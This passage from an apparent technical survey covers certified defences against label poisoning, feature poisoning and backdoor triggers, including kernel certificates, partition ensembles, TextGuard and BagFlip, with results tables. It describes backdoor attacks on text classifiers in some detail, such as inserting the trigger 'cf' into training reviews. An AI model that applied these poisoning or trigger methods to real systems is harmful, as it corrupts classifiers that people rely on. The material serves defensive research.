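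Harder tasks needed much less noise. On CIFAR10, with $q = 0.12$, half of the test images had correct, certified predictions at 175 flips. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the best setting was $q = 0.0001$, which certified 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips. The same number of flips was enough to defeat the undefended network on more than 99% of the test images. Little noise also worked best on IMDB film reviews, each represented by the average of its word vectors, but accuracy without an attack was only about 79%.

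All of these results depend on features learned without labels that the attacker could flip. The digit features came from a network trained on the other eight digits, and the dog and fish features came from one trained on ImageNet without those animals. The CIFAR10 features came from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. If a defender learned the features from the poisoned labels, $h$ would change with the attack and the proof would fail. In the experiments, $\lambda$ also depended partly on the training labels, so a flip could slightly change the weights. A strict guarantee requires choosing $\lambda$ without using those labels.

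Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the method also protects against attackers who alter an image so that it no longer fits its label. The proof does not support this, because altering an image changes its features, which changes the weights of all the examples.

### Why a very wide network behaves like a kernel method

The example with 100 emails suggests looking inside the model to find the worst labels directly. This seems hopeless for most deep networks because nobody can write down how the trained parameters depend on each label, but very wide networks are an exception.

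Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. A step that corrects the output for one training email also moves the output for a test email, and it moves it further if the two outputs respond to the same parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures this connection between a test input $t$ and a training example $i$:

$$Q_{ti} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_t),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\rangle\big].$$

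Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and the average is over its random starting parameters. These connections change during training in an ordinary network, but stay almost constant in a very wide one, because it has so many parameters that each barely changes. The very wide network then works like a kernel method, which classifies an input by adding up the training labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the input.

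*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) first used this kernel for certificates, against altered node features in graphs. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, applied it to labels. With a common training objective, the soft-margin loss, an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine. With labels $+1$ and $-1$, the sign of this sum gives the class:

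$$\sum_{i} y_i\, a_i\, Q_{ti}, \qquad 0 \le a_i \le C.$$

The constant $C$ limits the influence of any one example, and training chooses the $a_i$ that minimize

$$\frac12 \sum_{i,j} y_i y_j a_i a_j Q_{ij} - \sum_i a_i.$$

The problem is difficult because a flipped label can change every $a_i$. The attacker therefore has to solve one optimization problem inside another, choosing the labels that do the most damage after the model is retrained on them.

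### An exact answer that takes exponential time

Sabanayagam and colleagues turn the two problems into one. Training is a convex problem here, so a known set of equations and inequalities picks out its solutions. Adding these as constraints has the same effect as retraining. Some constraints still contain products, such as $z_i = \tilde{y}_i a_i$, but $\tilde{y}_i$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, and four linear inequalities express the product exactly:

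$$-a_i \le z_i \le a_i, \qquad a_i - C(1-\tilde{y}_i) \le z_i \le C(1+\tilde{y}_i) - a_i.$$

If $\tilde{y}_i = 1$, they leave only $z_i = a_i$, and if $\tilde{y}_i = -1$, only $z_i = -a_i$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be 0 or 1, and standard software can solve it. If the attacker's best result still has the original sign, the prediction is robust. Otherwise, the solution contains an attack that works. The certificate is therefore exact, since it fails only when the prediction is vulnerable.

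The program has three 0-or-1 variables for each labelled example, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most of the experiments used ten labelled nodes per class. On a two-class part of Cora-ML, this gives 20 labels, so a computer could also check all 6,195 ways to flip up to four of them. With 70 labels in seven classes, there are over a billion ways to change just four.

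Flipping a single label was a serious attack. On the two-class Cora-ML graph, certified accuracy against one flip was 79.1% for APPNP and 52.8% for GraphSAGE, both graph networks, and 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the citation links. The ranking of the graph networks changed between datasets, so none is the most robust in general.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of flips for each test node. In practice, the model usually trains once, and the attacker must pick one set for all of them. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also compute a collective certificate, which gives the number of test predictions guaranteed to stay unchanged whichever single set the attacker picks. With four flips, the node-by-node certificate covered no predictions, while the collective one covered over 40% for each of the graph networks compared. For a graph convolutional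 network, the collective share fell from 86.4% at one flip to 55.6% at two and 46.8% at three, and was the same at five flips as at four. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus in many settings but could not explain them.

### Sorting the labels instead

ScaLabelCert, one of two methods in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, removes the inner problem by choosing a small $C$. Suppose that

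$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1.$$

The slope of the training objective with respect to $a_i$ is $\sum_j y_i y_j a_j Q_{ij} - 1$, which then cannot be positive, whatever the labels. Raising an $a_i$ never makes the objective worse, so every $a_i$ takes its maximum value $C$. The weights no longer depend on the labels, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$.

The worst labels to flip are those with the largest contributions to the predicted class, and sorting finds them in time proportional to $n \log n$. Suppose seven training examples contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the attacker must flip contributions that add up to more than 6. The largest is only 5, but the two largest add up to 9, so the attacker needs two flips and the exact radius is 1. With more than two classes, the method repeats the calculation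 for each rival class and takes the smallest result.

The same method works for regression with a squared loss if the vector $(Q + \lambda I)^{-1}Q_t$ replaces the similarities. Here $Q_t$ lists the similarities between the test input and the training examples. The linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues has this form, so sorting would give its exact radius if $\lambda$ were fixed and no noise were used. For the 100 identical emails, the radius is 50 flips, compared with the 10 or 19 that random relabelling can certify.

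A small $C$ prevents the model from giving difficult examples extra weight, but accuracy remained competitive in cross-validation on CIFAR10. A single model trained on all 50,000 images kept some useful certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. However, this model took SimCLR features as input and had one hidden layer without a non-linear activation function, so it could only compute a linear function of those features. The experiment shows that exact certificates can handle large training sets, but it did not test them on a deep network that learns its own features from images.

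### Few parts against many

The standard radius of a partition ensemble is based on the assumption that one flipped label can change any member's vote to any class. EnsembleCert, the paper's second method, instead uses the number of flips needed to change each member's vote.

Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "spam", and "spam" wins ties. The attacker has to turn four votes, so the standard radius is 3. If the four easiest models to turn require 5, 12, 20 and 25 flips, the attack takes 62 flips and the radius is 61. With more classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the leading class to a third class, which narrows the gap by one vote instead of two but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that takes the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of parts. ScaLabelCert computes how many flips each model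 requires, or a lower bound on that number when there are more than two classes. The extra analysis took 5 seconds per CIFAR10 image with 50 parts and nearly 2 minutes with 500.

With strongly regularized regression models, few parts did better than many. The median here covers only correctly classified images:

| Dataset | Few parts | Median certified flips | Many parts | Median certified flips |
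|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

With ten parts, the standard calculation cannot certify a radius above 5. Its assumption is nearly right for a model trained on 50 images but far too pessimistic for a stable model trained on 5,000. In the experiments, the two certificates converged as the parts became small. Designers who rely on the standard certificate can get better results from it by cutting the data into tiny parts, even when this makes the ensemble less robust. In several comparisons, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than any ensemble of the same kind. On the digits 1 and 7, its certified accuracy was still nearly 80% at the radius where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

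But the result depends on the kind of model. With weak regularization ($\lambda = 0.01$ on CIFAR10), the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts, because a few flips could change the prediction of even a member trained on a lot of data. The many-part ensembles in the table are also weak baselines. Levine and Feizi reached a median of 448 on MNIST with 1,200 ordinary networks, and their guarantee covers relabelled examples as well. For CIFAR10, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, cite a certified accuracy of 50% at 392 flips for 1,000 parts. Both figures are higher than those of the few-part ensembles, even though misclassified images count against the method. So the experiments show that the standard radius badly underestimates the robustness of small ensembles of stable models, but not that small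 ensembles give the best guarantees available.

### From infinite to finite width

ScaLabelCert is exact for the kernel classifier, and for a network only in the limit of infinite width. If the narrowest layer of a network has width $N$, its output differs from the kernel classifier's by an amount of order

$$\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt{N}},$$

with a probability that approaches 1 as $N$ grows. This expression is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million, so a network a thousand times wider is only about sixteen times closer. It also leaves out a constant factor that depends on the network and the data.

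A certificate therefore carries over to a real network only if the kernel classifier's worst output under attack is further from the decision boundary than this difference. Near the boundary, the network may change its prediction within the certified radius, or keep it under an attack that changes the kernel classifier's. A defender who wants the full guarantee can use the kernel classifier itself, but its similarities are fixed before training, so it cannot learn new features from the data as an ordinary deep network does. This is one reason good features from elsewhere matter so much in these experiments.

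EnsembleCert accepts any valid lower bound on the number of label flips a member can withstand, so it does not need infinite-width networks. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* tests this on CIFAR10 with finite linear networks, using an older method that bounds every parameter update an attacker could cause. The ensemble's certified accuracy rose substantially, but the bounds took so much computation that the test covered only a few parts. On similar single models, the older method's bounds were also much looser than ScaLabelCert's.

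### Graphs with poisoned labels and edges

Gosch and colleagues want guarantees for ordinary graph networks with hundreds of labels, so they return to partition ensembles and the standard radius. To defend against flipped labels, they give every model the whole graph but only its own share of the labels. For altered edges, they divide the edges among the models instead and give every model all the labels. A hash of the nodes' features assigns each label or edge to a part, so an attacker who cannot change the features cannot move other items between parts. Each flipped label, added edge or deleted edge therefore affects only one model.

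Plain splitting fails because graphs have too few labels or edges to divide among many models. In these experiments, Cora-ML has 843 training labels for seven classes, so with 80 parts each model gets about ten labels. The ensemble's accuracy without an attack was only about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single graph convolutional network. Splitting the 7,981 citation edges into 800 parts also gives each model only about ten.

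The remedy, called ST-GPA, lets each model fill in the missing data itself. For labels, it first spreads the few known ones along the citations. A table $S$ holds a score for each node and class, and the method repeatedly updates it by

$$S \leftarrow \alpha \tilde{A} S + (1-\alpha) Y,$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is a normalized table of the graph's edges, $Y$ holds the part's known labels, and $\alpha = 0.9$ sets how much a node takes from its neighbours. The 50 nodes with the highest scores in each class receive that label. A graph network then trains on the enlarged set and adds its own most confident predictions as further labels. For edges, a first network guesses the classes from the sparse graph, the method links nodes that probably share a class, and a second network trains on the result. The invented graph can have 20 times as many edges as the original.

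The proof still holds because each model fills in data using only its own part and the information assumed to be clean. A flipped label may now affect hundreds of nodes, but only within one model, and the standard radius is already calculated as if that model were compromised.

With the added labels, accuracy generally recovered to 70–80%, and certified accuracy fell more slowly as the number of flips grew. With 80 parts, the radius can reach 40 flips, nearly 5% of Cora-ML's training labels. The label certificate also worked on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers.

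The natural baseline for the edge results is again a network that ignores edges. Its accuracy was 74.0% on Cora-ML, 73.1% on PubMed and 70.4% on CiteSeer, where the graph convolutional network reached 67.5%. Gosch and colleagues rightly count only certified accuracy above this baseline. ST-GPA exceeded the baseline where plain splitting did not, but the margin was modest, with accuracy around 76% before any attack in their comparison of three graph networks.

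As with AuditVotes, the real citations may account for little of this margin. A model with ten citations for 2,810 papers must build nearly its whole graph from the words and labels. This would explain why adding more parts hardly reduced accuracy. The same procedure with no real edges would also be immune to edge attacks, so it would be a better baseline than a network without self-training.

Protecting against both attacks at once requires splitting labels and edges together. With 200 to 250 parts, this gave useful certificates on PubMed, which has 5,915 training labels. The smaller graphs allowed only about ten parts, and a single poisoned label or edge left almost no certified accuracy. All of the filling-in relies on linked nodes usually sharing a class, and Gosch and colleagues expect graphs without this pattern to need different methods.

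## Splitting the features: one guarantee for changes in training and test data

Splitting the training examples gives no protection against an attacker who can alter all of them slightly. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) gives the example of a sensor network in which each feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its reading in every training example and in the test input. The paper's method, Feature Partition Aggregation, therefore divides the features, rather than the training examples, among the models. Each model trains on all the examples and labels but sees only its own features, both in training and at test time.

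### One vote per altered feature

Suppose the attacker falsifies sensor 8, which only one model uses. The other models train on the same data as before and, because training is deterministic, are unchanged. They also receive the same values from the test input, so their votes stay the same. This holds whether the attacker changed the sensor's training records, its test reading or both.

At worst, each altered feature moves one vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The formula for the certified radius $r$ is therefore the same as for Deep Partition Aggregation, about half the gap in votes, but $r$ now counts features instead of examples. Suppose 21 models predict whether a river will flood, with 15 voting "flood" and 6 voting "no flood". The gap is 9, so the radius is 4. Four falsified sensor readings can narrow the vote to 11 against 10, and a fifth can reverse it.

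Let $A_{\text{train}}$ be the set of features that the attacker altered in at least one training example, and $A_{\text{test}}$ the set altered in the test input. The prediction stays the same whenever

$$|A_{\text{train}} \cup A_{\text{test}}| \le r.$$

An attacker who falsified sensors 3 and 8 in the old records and sensors 8 and 12 today has altered three features, because sensor 8 counts once. The condition covers evasion ($A_{\text{train}}$ is empty), poisoning ($A_{\text{test}}$ is empty) and backdoor attacks (neither is empty). The certificate compares the altered model on the altered input with the clean model on the clean input. An ensemble split by examples rather than by features covers only changes to the training set.

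The guarantee assumes clean labels and no added training examples, which excludes two common attacks. Every model trains on all the labels, so a single flipped label could affect every vote. A backdoor attack that inserts spam messages labelled "legitimate" breaks both assumptions, so the guarantee does not cover it.

Hammoudeh and Lowd propose to cover flipped labels by also dividing the examples, or only their labels, among the models. The budget then counts altered features and flipped labels together. However, the proof has a gap because the rule that assigns examples to models may depend on their features and labels. If the rule adds up the pixel values, as in Levine and Feizi's experiments, an attacker who alters one pixel position in every image can reshuffle the examples among all the models. Gosch and colleagues require that the part an object falls into not depend on the value of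 any other object that the attacker can alter, and the pixel-sum rule violates this condition. Assigning examples by row number would satisfy it, since this attacker cannot add or remove rows.

### Few features or few examples

The two ways of splitting measure the size of an attack very differently. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, with 1,024 pixels each, some attacks compare as follows:

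| Change to the training data | Examples changed | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the same pixel position in every image | 50,000 | 1 |
| Rewrite one image completely | 1 | 1,024 |
| Alter one pixel in each of 30 images, always at a different position | 30 | 30 |
| Flip one label | 1 | Not covered |
| Add one image | 1 | Not covered |

With 180 models, 41.0% of the test images had a correct prediction and a certificate for 25 altered pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this allows up to 1.25 million altered pixels across the training set, but all of them must lie in the same 25 positions. Thirty altered pixels in thirty images, as in the third row, exceed the limit.

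Each budget allows attacks that the other doesn't, so the better choice depends on where the data comes from. Limiting the number of bad examples makes sense when thousands of strangers each submit a review, while limiting the number of bad columns makes sense when a bank joins columns from several suppliers. If the bank knows that five columns come from one supplier, it can also give all five to the same model, so that a dishonest supplier controls one vote instead of five.

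### Results against hiding random features

Hammoudeh and Lowd mainly compared their method with randomized ablation, which uses one network to classify many random subsets of the features and gives guarantees only against evasion. They used a 2022 version with a tighter bound. Besides the two image collections, they tested on two datasets with numeric targets. Weather has three million records, and the task is to predict temperature to within 3°C. Ames contains house sales, and the task is to predict prices to within 15%. For these two, the ensemble returns the median of its models' predictions. The median exceeds a limit only if most of the predictions do, so a vote between two labels, above the limit or not, can certify it.

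The table shows each method at the setting that gives it the highest median radius. The image results for feature splitting use the run-off vote of Rezaei and colleagues.

| Data | Features | Median radius, splitting | Median radius, ablation | Accuracy, splitting | Accuracy, ablation | Time per input, splitting | Time per input, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 1,024 | 13 | 10 | 62.4% | 64.7% | 7.3 ms | 5.4 s |
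| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 10 | 87.2% | 93.1% | 2.9 ms | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 1 | 76.1% | 75.2% | 0.10 ms | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 1 | 65.5% | 67.2% | 0.35 ms | 0.38 s |

With fewer models, splitting could match ablation's radius with higher accuracy on all four datasets. On CIFAR10, it was 75.0% accurate at a median radius of 10. Certification was 235 to 3,134 times faster because splitting runs each model once, whereas ablation evaluates up to 100,000 altered copies of the input. Training took about ten times longer on the image datasets, although the models can train in parallel.

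The larger radii on images must come from better votes, since the bound is no stronger. With 115 models, each one sees about nine pixels of a CIFAR10 image, and altering 13 pixels can affect 11.3% of the votes. If ablation also shows nine pixels, chosen at random, the same attack affects 10.9% of the copies. One likely reason for the better votes is that each network always sees the same pixels and can specialize in them, while the ablation network has to handle any subset. Giving each model an evenly spaced grid of pixels also raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random split. Splitting and ablation used different networks, however, so part of the gain over ablation may not come from splitting.

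On the tabular datasets, the comparison favours splitting for a similar reason. Splitting used ensembles of decision trees, which work very well on such data. Ablation needs a model that can handle hidden values, and it used a linear one. When Hammoudeh and Lowd also used linear models in the split ensemble, its median radius was 3 on Weather and 2 on Ames, still above ablation's 1.

### Splitting a vocabulary

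Splitting by position does not suit text, because inserting a trigger word shifts all the later words. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead assigns each word to one of several groups by a hash of the word, so a word falls in the same group in every training and test text. A separate model for each group trains on that group's words, with the label of the whole text. *TextGuard* sorts the words within each group in a fixed order, such as by their numbers in a dictionary, so rearranging a sentence does not change any model's input.

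In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses the trigger "cf" against three models. The attacker inserts it into favourable film reviews in the training data, one of which becomes "good and cf solid storytelling". The hash splits this review into "cf storytelling", "solid" and "and good", all labelled positive. Only the first model receives "cf", and it learns to associate the trigger with positive reviews. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to a negative review, "a soggy, shapeless cf mess ... just a dumb excuse". The first model receives "just mess excuse cf" and votes "positive". The second receives "a a shapeless soggy" and the third "dumb" with some punctuation. The trigger is absent from the second and third models' training data and inputs, so they vote "negative", as they would have without the attack, and outvote the first.

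A trigger made of $s$ different words affects at most $s$ groups, even if the attacker inserts it into every training review. The models for the other groups receive the same training texts and test words as they would without the trigger, so their votes do not change. The same formula therefore gives the number of trigger words that the prediction can withstand. With seven models and a clean vote of 6 to 1, that number is 2. It can never exceed 3 with seven models, or 1 with three. The certificate also covers words inserted only into the test text, but it does not cover deleted or replaced words, which can change any group.

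Pei and colleagues also certify a whole test set at once. A given trigger always reaches the same groups, so they try every possible choice of groups and keep the worst result. With seven models, this raised certified accuracy against two trigger words from 33.3% to 40.0% on HSOL, a collection of short texts labelled toxic or normal.

### Wrong labels remain

If the attacker also relabels the poisoned texts, the wrong labels reach every model. The certificate then proves only that the trigger does no further harm, because it compares the attacked ensemble with one trained on the same wrong labels but without the trigger words. In their experiments, Pei and colleagues assigned the wrong labels to random texts. An attacker who chose the texts carefully might lower accuracy more, and the certificate would not rule that out.

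The results on HSOL show the cost. All the TextGuard columns use seven models, and the undefended model faces an attack that poisons 10% of the training texts:

| Trigger words | No defence, under attack | Labels unchanged | 10% relabelled | 30% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 82.9% | 76.1% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 3.5% |

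These figures count only texts outside the class that the attacker wants the model to predict. HSOL has two classes, so all the counted texts are "normal", and a classifier that always predicted "normal" would score 100% in every row. The figures are useful for comparing trigger sizes, but readers also need the accuracy on both classes to interpret them.

TextGuard still achieved much higher certified accuracy than methods that split by examples. Poisoning 1% of HSOL's 5,823 training texts affects about 58 examples, and Deep Partition Aggregation needs at least 116 parts to withstand them. With so many parts, the individual models are poor. Its certified accuracy was 12.4% and bagging's was 5.2%, while TextGuard with three models reached 62.3% against a single trigger word. On SST-2, a set of one-sentence film reviews, both other methods scored zero and TextGuard scored 39.0%. TextGuard also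 trained faster on SST-2, taking 2.3 minutes compared with 10.4 for Deep Partition Aggregation and over an hour for bagging.

### The measured results belong to another version

TextGuard did much better against actual attacks, but Pei and colleagues ran those tests with a practical version that has no certificate. This version gives every model the whole test text in its original order. It splits only suspected trigger words, which are words whose removal strongly changes an ordinary model's internal features in many training texts. All other words go to every model.

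The table gives the share of texts containing the trigger that received the attacker's label, first without a defence and then with this version. The attacker poisoned and relabelled 10% of the training data. The trigger was a rare string such as "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", or a particular grammatical structure.

| Data | Rare string | Sentence | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|
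| SST-2 | 100% → 15.7% | 100% → 19.1% | 89.1% → 35.4% |
| HSOL | 99.8% → 12.1% | 100% → 10.4% | 98.2% → 44.2% |
| AG's News | 100% → 1.6% | 100% → 1.3% | 99.8% → 33.0% |

The structural attack still succeeded in more than 50% of cases against each of the five uncertified defences in the comparison. TextGuard's accuracy on clean texts fell by roughly two to five points. The defence was less effective when the trigger was a writing style. On SST-2, the style attack still succeeded in 67.9% of cases, compared with 77.4% without a defence.

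A test on HSOL gives a good indication of how much of this the certified version would achieve. When the models saw only their own groups of the test words, accuracy fell from about 91% to 81%, and the trigger sentence succeeded in 78.3% of cases instead of 10.4%. This is expected, since its five words can reach five of the seven groups. The structural attack succeeded in 87.4% of cases. Most of the practical version's strength against longer triggers therefore comes from the step that makes the proof no longer apply.

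### What no single model can see

Both methods lose information that more training data cannot restore. Suppose a payment is fraudulent exactly when the buyer's country differs from the card's country. Suppose also that there are only two countries, equally common among buyers and among cards, and that the two features are independent. Then neither feature alone helps predict fraud. A model given both features can classify every payment correctly. If the split assigns them to different models, no model can do better than chance, however many payments it trains on. Splitting by examples avoids this because each model still trains on complete payments.

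Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy usually falls gradually as they are split among more models. On CIFAR10, it fell from 95.4% with one model to 78.6% with 25 and 53.5% with 250. The weather records have only 128 features to divide, and accuracy on them fell from 92.7% with one model to 76.1% with 21 and 28.7% with 101. The median radius on these records peaked at 4 with 21 models and fell to 1 with 51, because wrong votes cancel out right ones. Letting several models share each feature, as Finite Aggregation does with examples, improved on a random split by at most 3.5 points on CIFAR10, and an evenly spaced split usually helped more.

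The certified version of TextGuard ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so every model receives the same input for both and the ensemble must give them the same label. Negation is also harder to detect, because with seven groups, a given pair of words such as "not" and "bad" has only about a one in seven chance of reaching the same model.

The certified version of TextGuard has no more information than a classifier that only counts words, and each of its models has less. Pei and colleagues argue that TextGuard captures relations between words, because it reaches 89.3% accuracy on SST-2 against the word counter's 80.7% and correctly classifies "not a bad journey at all", which the word counter gets wrong. But the 89.3% comes from the practical version, which reads whole sentences. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be poorly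 suited to tasks where context is essential, such as question answering.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found that TextGuard had poor accuracy on clean texts, and attributed this to the hash breaking up grammar and meaning. The paper's own method, which smooths the classifier with random changes instead of dividing the vocabulary, did better on almost every measure with the same number of base models. The comparison covers only accuracy and three particular backdoor attacks, so it does not show which method can prove more robustness.

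*Guarding the Gate* (2024) applies TextGuard's argument to models that describe an input by a list of human-readable concepts and classify it from that list. A trigger made of a few concepts again reaches at most as many groups. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) looks for the words responsible when an attack defeats an ensemble whose models see random subsets of the features. It could pick out these words in tests with backdoor triggers and with word substitutions by TextFooler, and it certifies a minimum share of the altered words that it will detect. This helps a defender investigate a successful attack, but it doesn't give the individual models any more of the text to work with.

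## Backdoors: adding noise to subsampled training data and to the test input

A certificate against evasion describes a model that is already trained, so an attacker who can alter the training data can weaken the certificate in advance. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, designed an attack that imperceptibly changes training images of one class and leaves their labels correct. The attacker searches for the changes that most reduce that class's average certified radius after the defender trains on them.

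With ships as the target class in CIFAR10, the average radius under Gaussian noise fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on ships fell from 85.8% to 26.8%. The average radius fell less with two training methods that aim for larger radii, by 36% for one and 46% for the other.

The certificates remained valid, because the poisoned models were easier to attack. The average distortion needed to fool the smoothed classifier on an image of a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13. A defender who adds noise only to test inputs therefore gets correct proofs about a poisoned model. Preventing this requires a certificate that also covers the training data.

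### Noise on the whole training set

The most direct method, from Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, puts all the training features and labels and the test input into one list of symbols and randomly replaces some of them. It treats training and prediction as one function, so the certificate of Lee and colleagues gives a single limit on the number of symbols the attacker may alter anywhere in the list.

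The experiment used 10,000 small networks trained on 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, and each pixel and label was flipped with probability 0.1. For 36% of the test images, the prediction was correct and certified against two changes. Two is the most that 10,000 networks can certify at this noise level, because three changes require a vote share of 0.999314 and even a unanimous vote establishes only 0.999309 at the paper's error probability of 0.001.

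Even the smallest ordinary backdoor needs three changes, since the attacker must mark one pixel in a training image, relabel that image and mark the same pixel in the test image. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness against backdoors.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, added Gaussian noise to the features of every training example instead. Suppose the attacker adds the same trigger $\delta$ to $r$ training examples, and the smoothed classifier chooses between two classes with a vote share of $p$. The prediction is safe if

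$$\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The factor $\sqrt{r}$ appears because the proof treats the training set as one long vector. Moving $r$ of its examples by $\delta$ moves the whole vector by a distance of $\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so the noise must grow with the square root of the number of poisoned examples.

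This is very restrictive in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives $\|\delta\|_2 = 1$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the formula covers only six poisoned images. Covering 127 images, or 1% of the 12,665 training images of the digits 0 and 1, would require a $\sigma$ of about 4.6. Noise of that size is several times the full range of a pixel and would hide almost all of the digit.

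The guarantee in *RAB* compares two predictions for the same triggered test input, one from models trained on the poisoned features and one from models trained on the clean features. It therefore does not cover triggers that already fool the clean models. As with TextGuard, the proof also does not cover harm from relabelling alone.

At test time, each model in *RAB* adds its own fixed noise vector to the input, which improves accuracy by making the input resemble the noisy training data. The method generates this vector from a hash of the trained model, so the vector is a deterministic part of the base classifier. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, Weber and colleagues also found an algorithm that computes the smoothed prediction exactly, without training many models.

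### A small subsample with noise

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, avoid heavy noise by combining random replacement with bagging. Their method repeats the following steps, usually 1,000 times:

1. Draw $s$ of the $n$ training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Apply random replacement to these examples, keeping each feature with probability $\alpha$ and changing it to any given other value with probability $\beta$. If the attacker may also change labels, do the same to the labels.
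3. Train a model on the resulting examples.
4. Add the same noise to the features of the test input and record the model's prediction.

The most frequent prediction wins. If the attacker cannot alter the test input, the last step uses it without noise.

The certificate covers an attacker who modifies up to $r$ training examples, with at most $\ell$ altered features in each, and who may also alter up to $\ell$ features of the test input. The attacker may not add or remove examples. Each draw picks a poisoned example with probability $r/n$, so a subsample contains exactly $c$ of them with probability

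$$\Pr[c] = \binom{s}{c}\left(\frac{r}{n}\right)^{c}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^{s-c}.$$

Such a subsample, together with the test input, has at most $(c+1)\ell$ altered positions. Let $t$ be the number of these positions that have the original value after the noise, minus the number that have the attacker's value. As in the certificate of Lee and colleagues, the likelihood ratio is

$$\eta = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{t}.$$

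Each pair $(c, t)$ therefore defines a region where the likelihood ratio is constant. The region's probability is $\Pr[c]$ multiplied by the probability of $t$ given $c$. This conditional probability is easy to compute because each altered position independently adds 1 to $t$ with probability $\alpha$, subtracts 1 with probability $\beta$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The usual greedy calculation then gives the lowest possible vote share after the attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst attack poisons all $r$ examples allowed and alters all $\ell$ features allowed in each.

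### Five poisoned emails

Take 1,000 training emails with binary features, subsamples of 50 and $\alpha = 0.8$. The attacker alters one feature in each of five training emails and one feature of the test email. About 77.8% of the subsamples contain no poisoned email, 19.6% contain one, and only 2.6% contain two or more. Adding up the regions with the same $t$ gives:

| $t$ | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Likelihood ratio |
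|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.013 | below 0.001 | 64 or more |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.008 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.158 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.158 | 0.632 | 1/4 |
| −2 or less | 0.008 | 0.139 | 1/16 or less |

The worst classifier votes for the predicted class everywhere in the first four rows, which contribute 0.834 to the vote share before the attack and 0.229 after it. Reaching one half after the attack takes another 0.271 from the row for $t = -1$, which corresponds to 0.068 before the attack. The prediction is therefore safe if the vote share before the attack is above 0.902.

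A single altered feature in the test email already requires a vote share of 0.875, so the five poisoned emails add very little to the requirement. If the defender instead put the same noise on all 1,000 emails, the six altered features would require a vote share of 0.9990. Establishing that share at an error probability of 0.001 would take about 7,000 models that all agree, compared with 67 for a share of 0.902.

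An altered test email is much harder to defend against than a poisoned training email, because every model has to classify the test email, whereas most models never see any given poisoned training email. With a vote share of 0.90, the certificate covers 20 poisoned emails if the test email is clean, but only four if the attacker also alters one of its features. Certifying against a trigger that alters three features of the test email requires a vote share of 0.992, even if the training set is clean.

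### Attacks that leave the test input alone

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images and malware features, but not on text. They first compared it with plain bagging against attackers who alter only the training set. On MNIST, with black-and-white pixels, subsamples of 100 images and one altered pixel in each poisoned image, the certified accuracies were:

| Poisoned images | Bagging | BagFlip, $\alpha = 0.9$ | BagFlip, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
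|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 300 | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 600 | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 1,200 | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |

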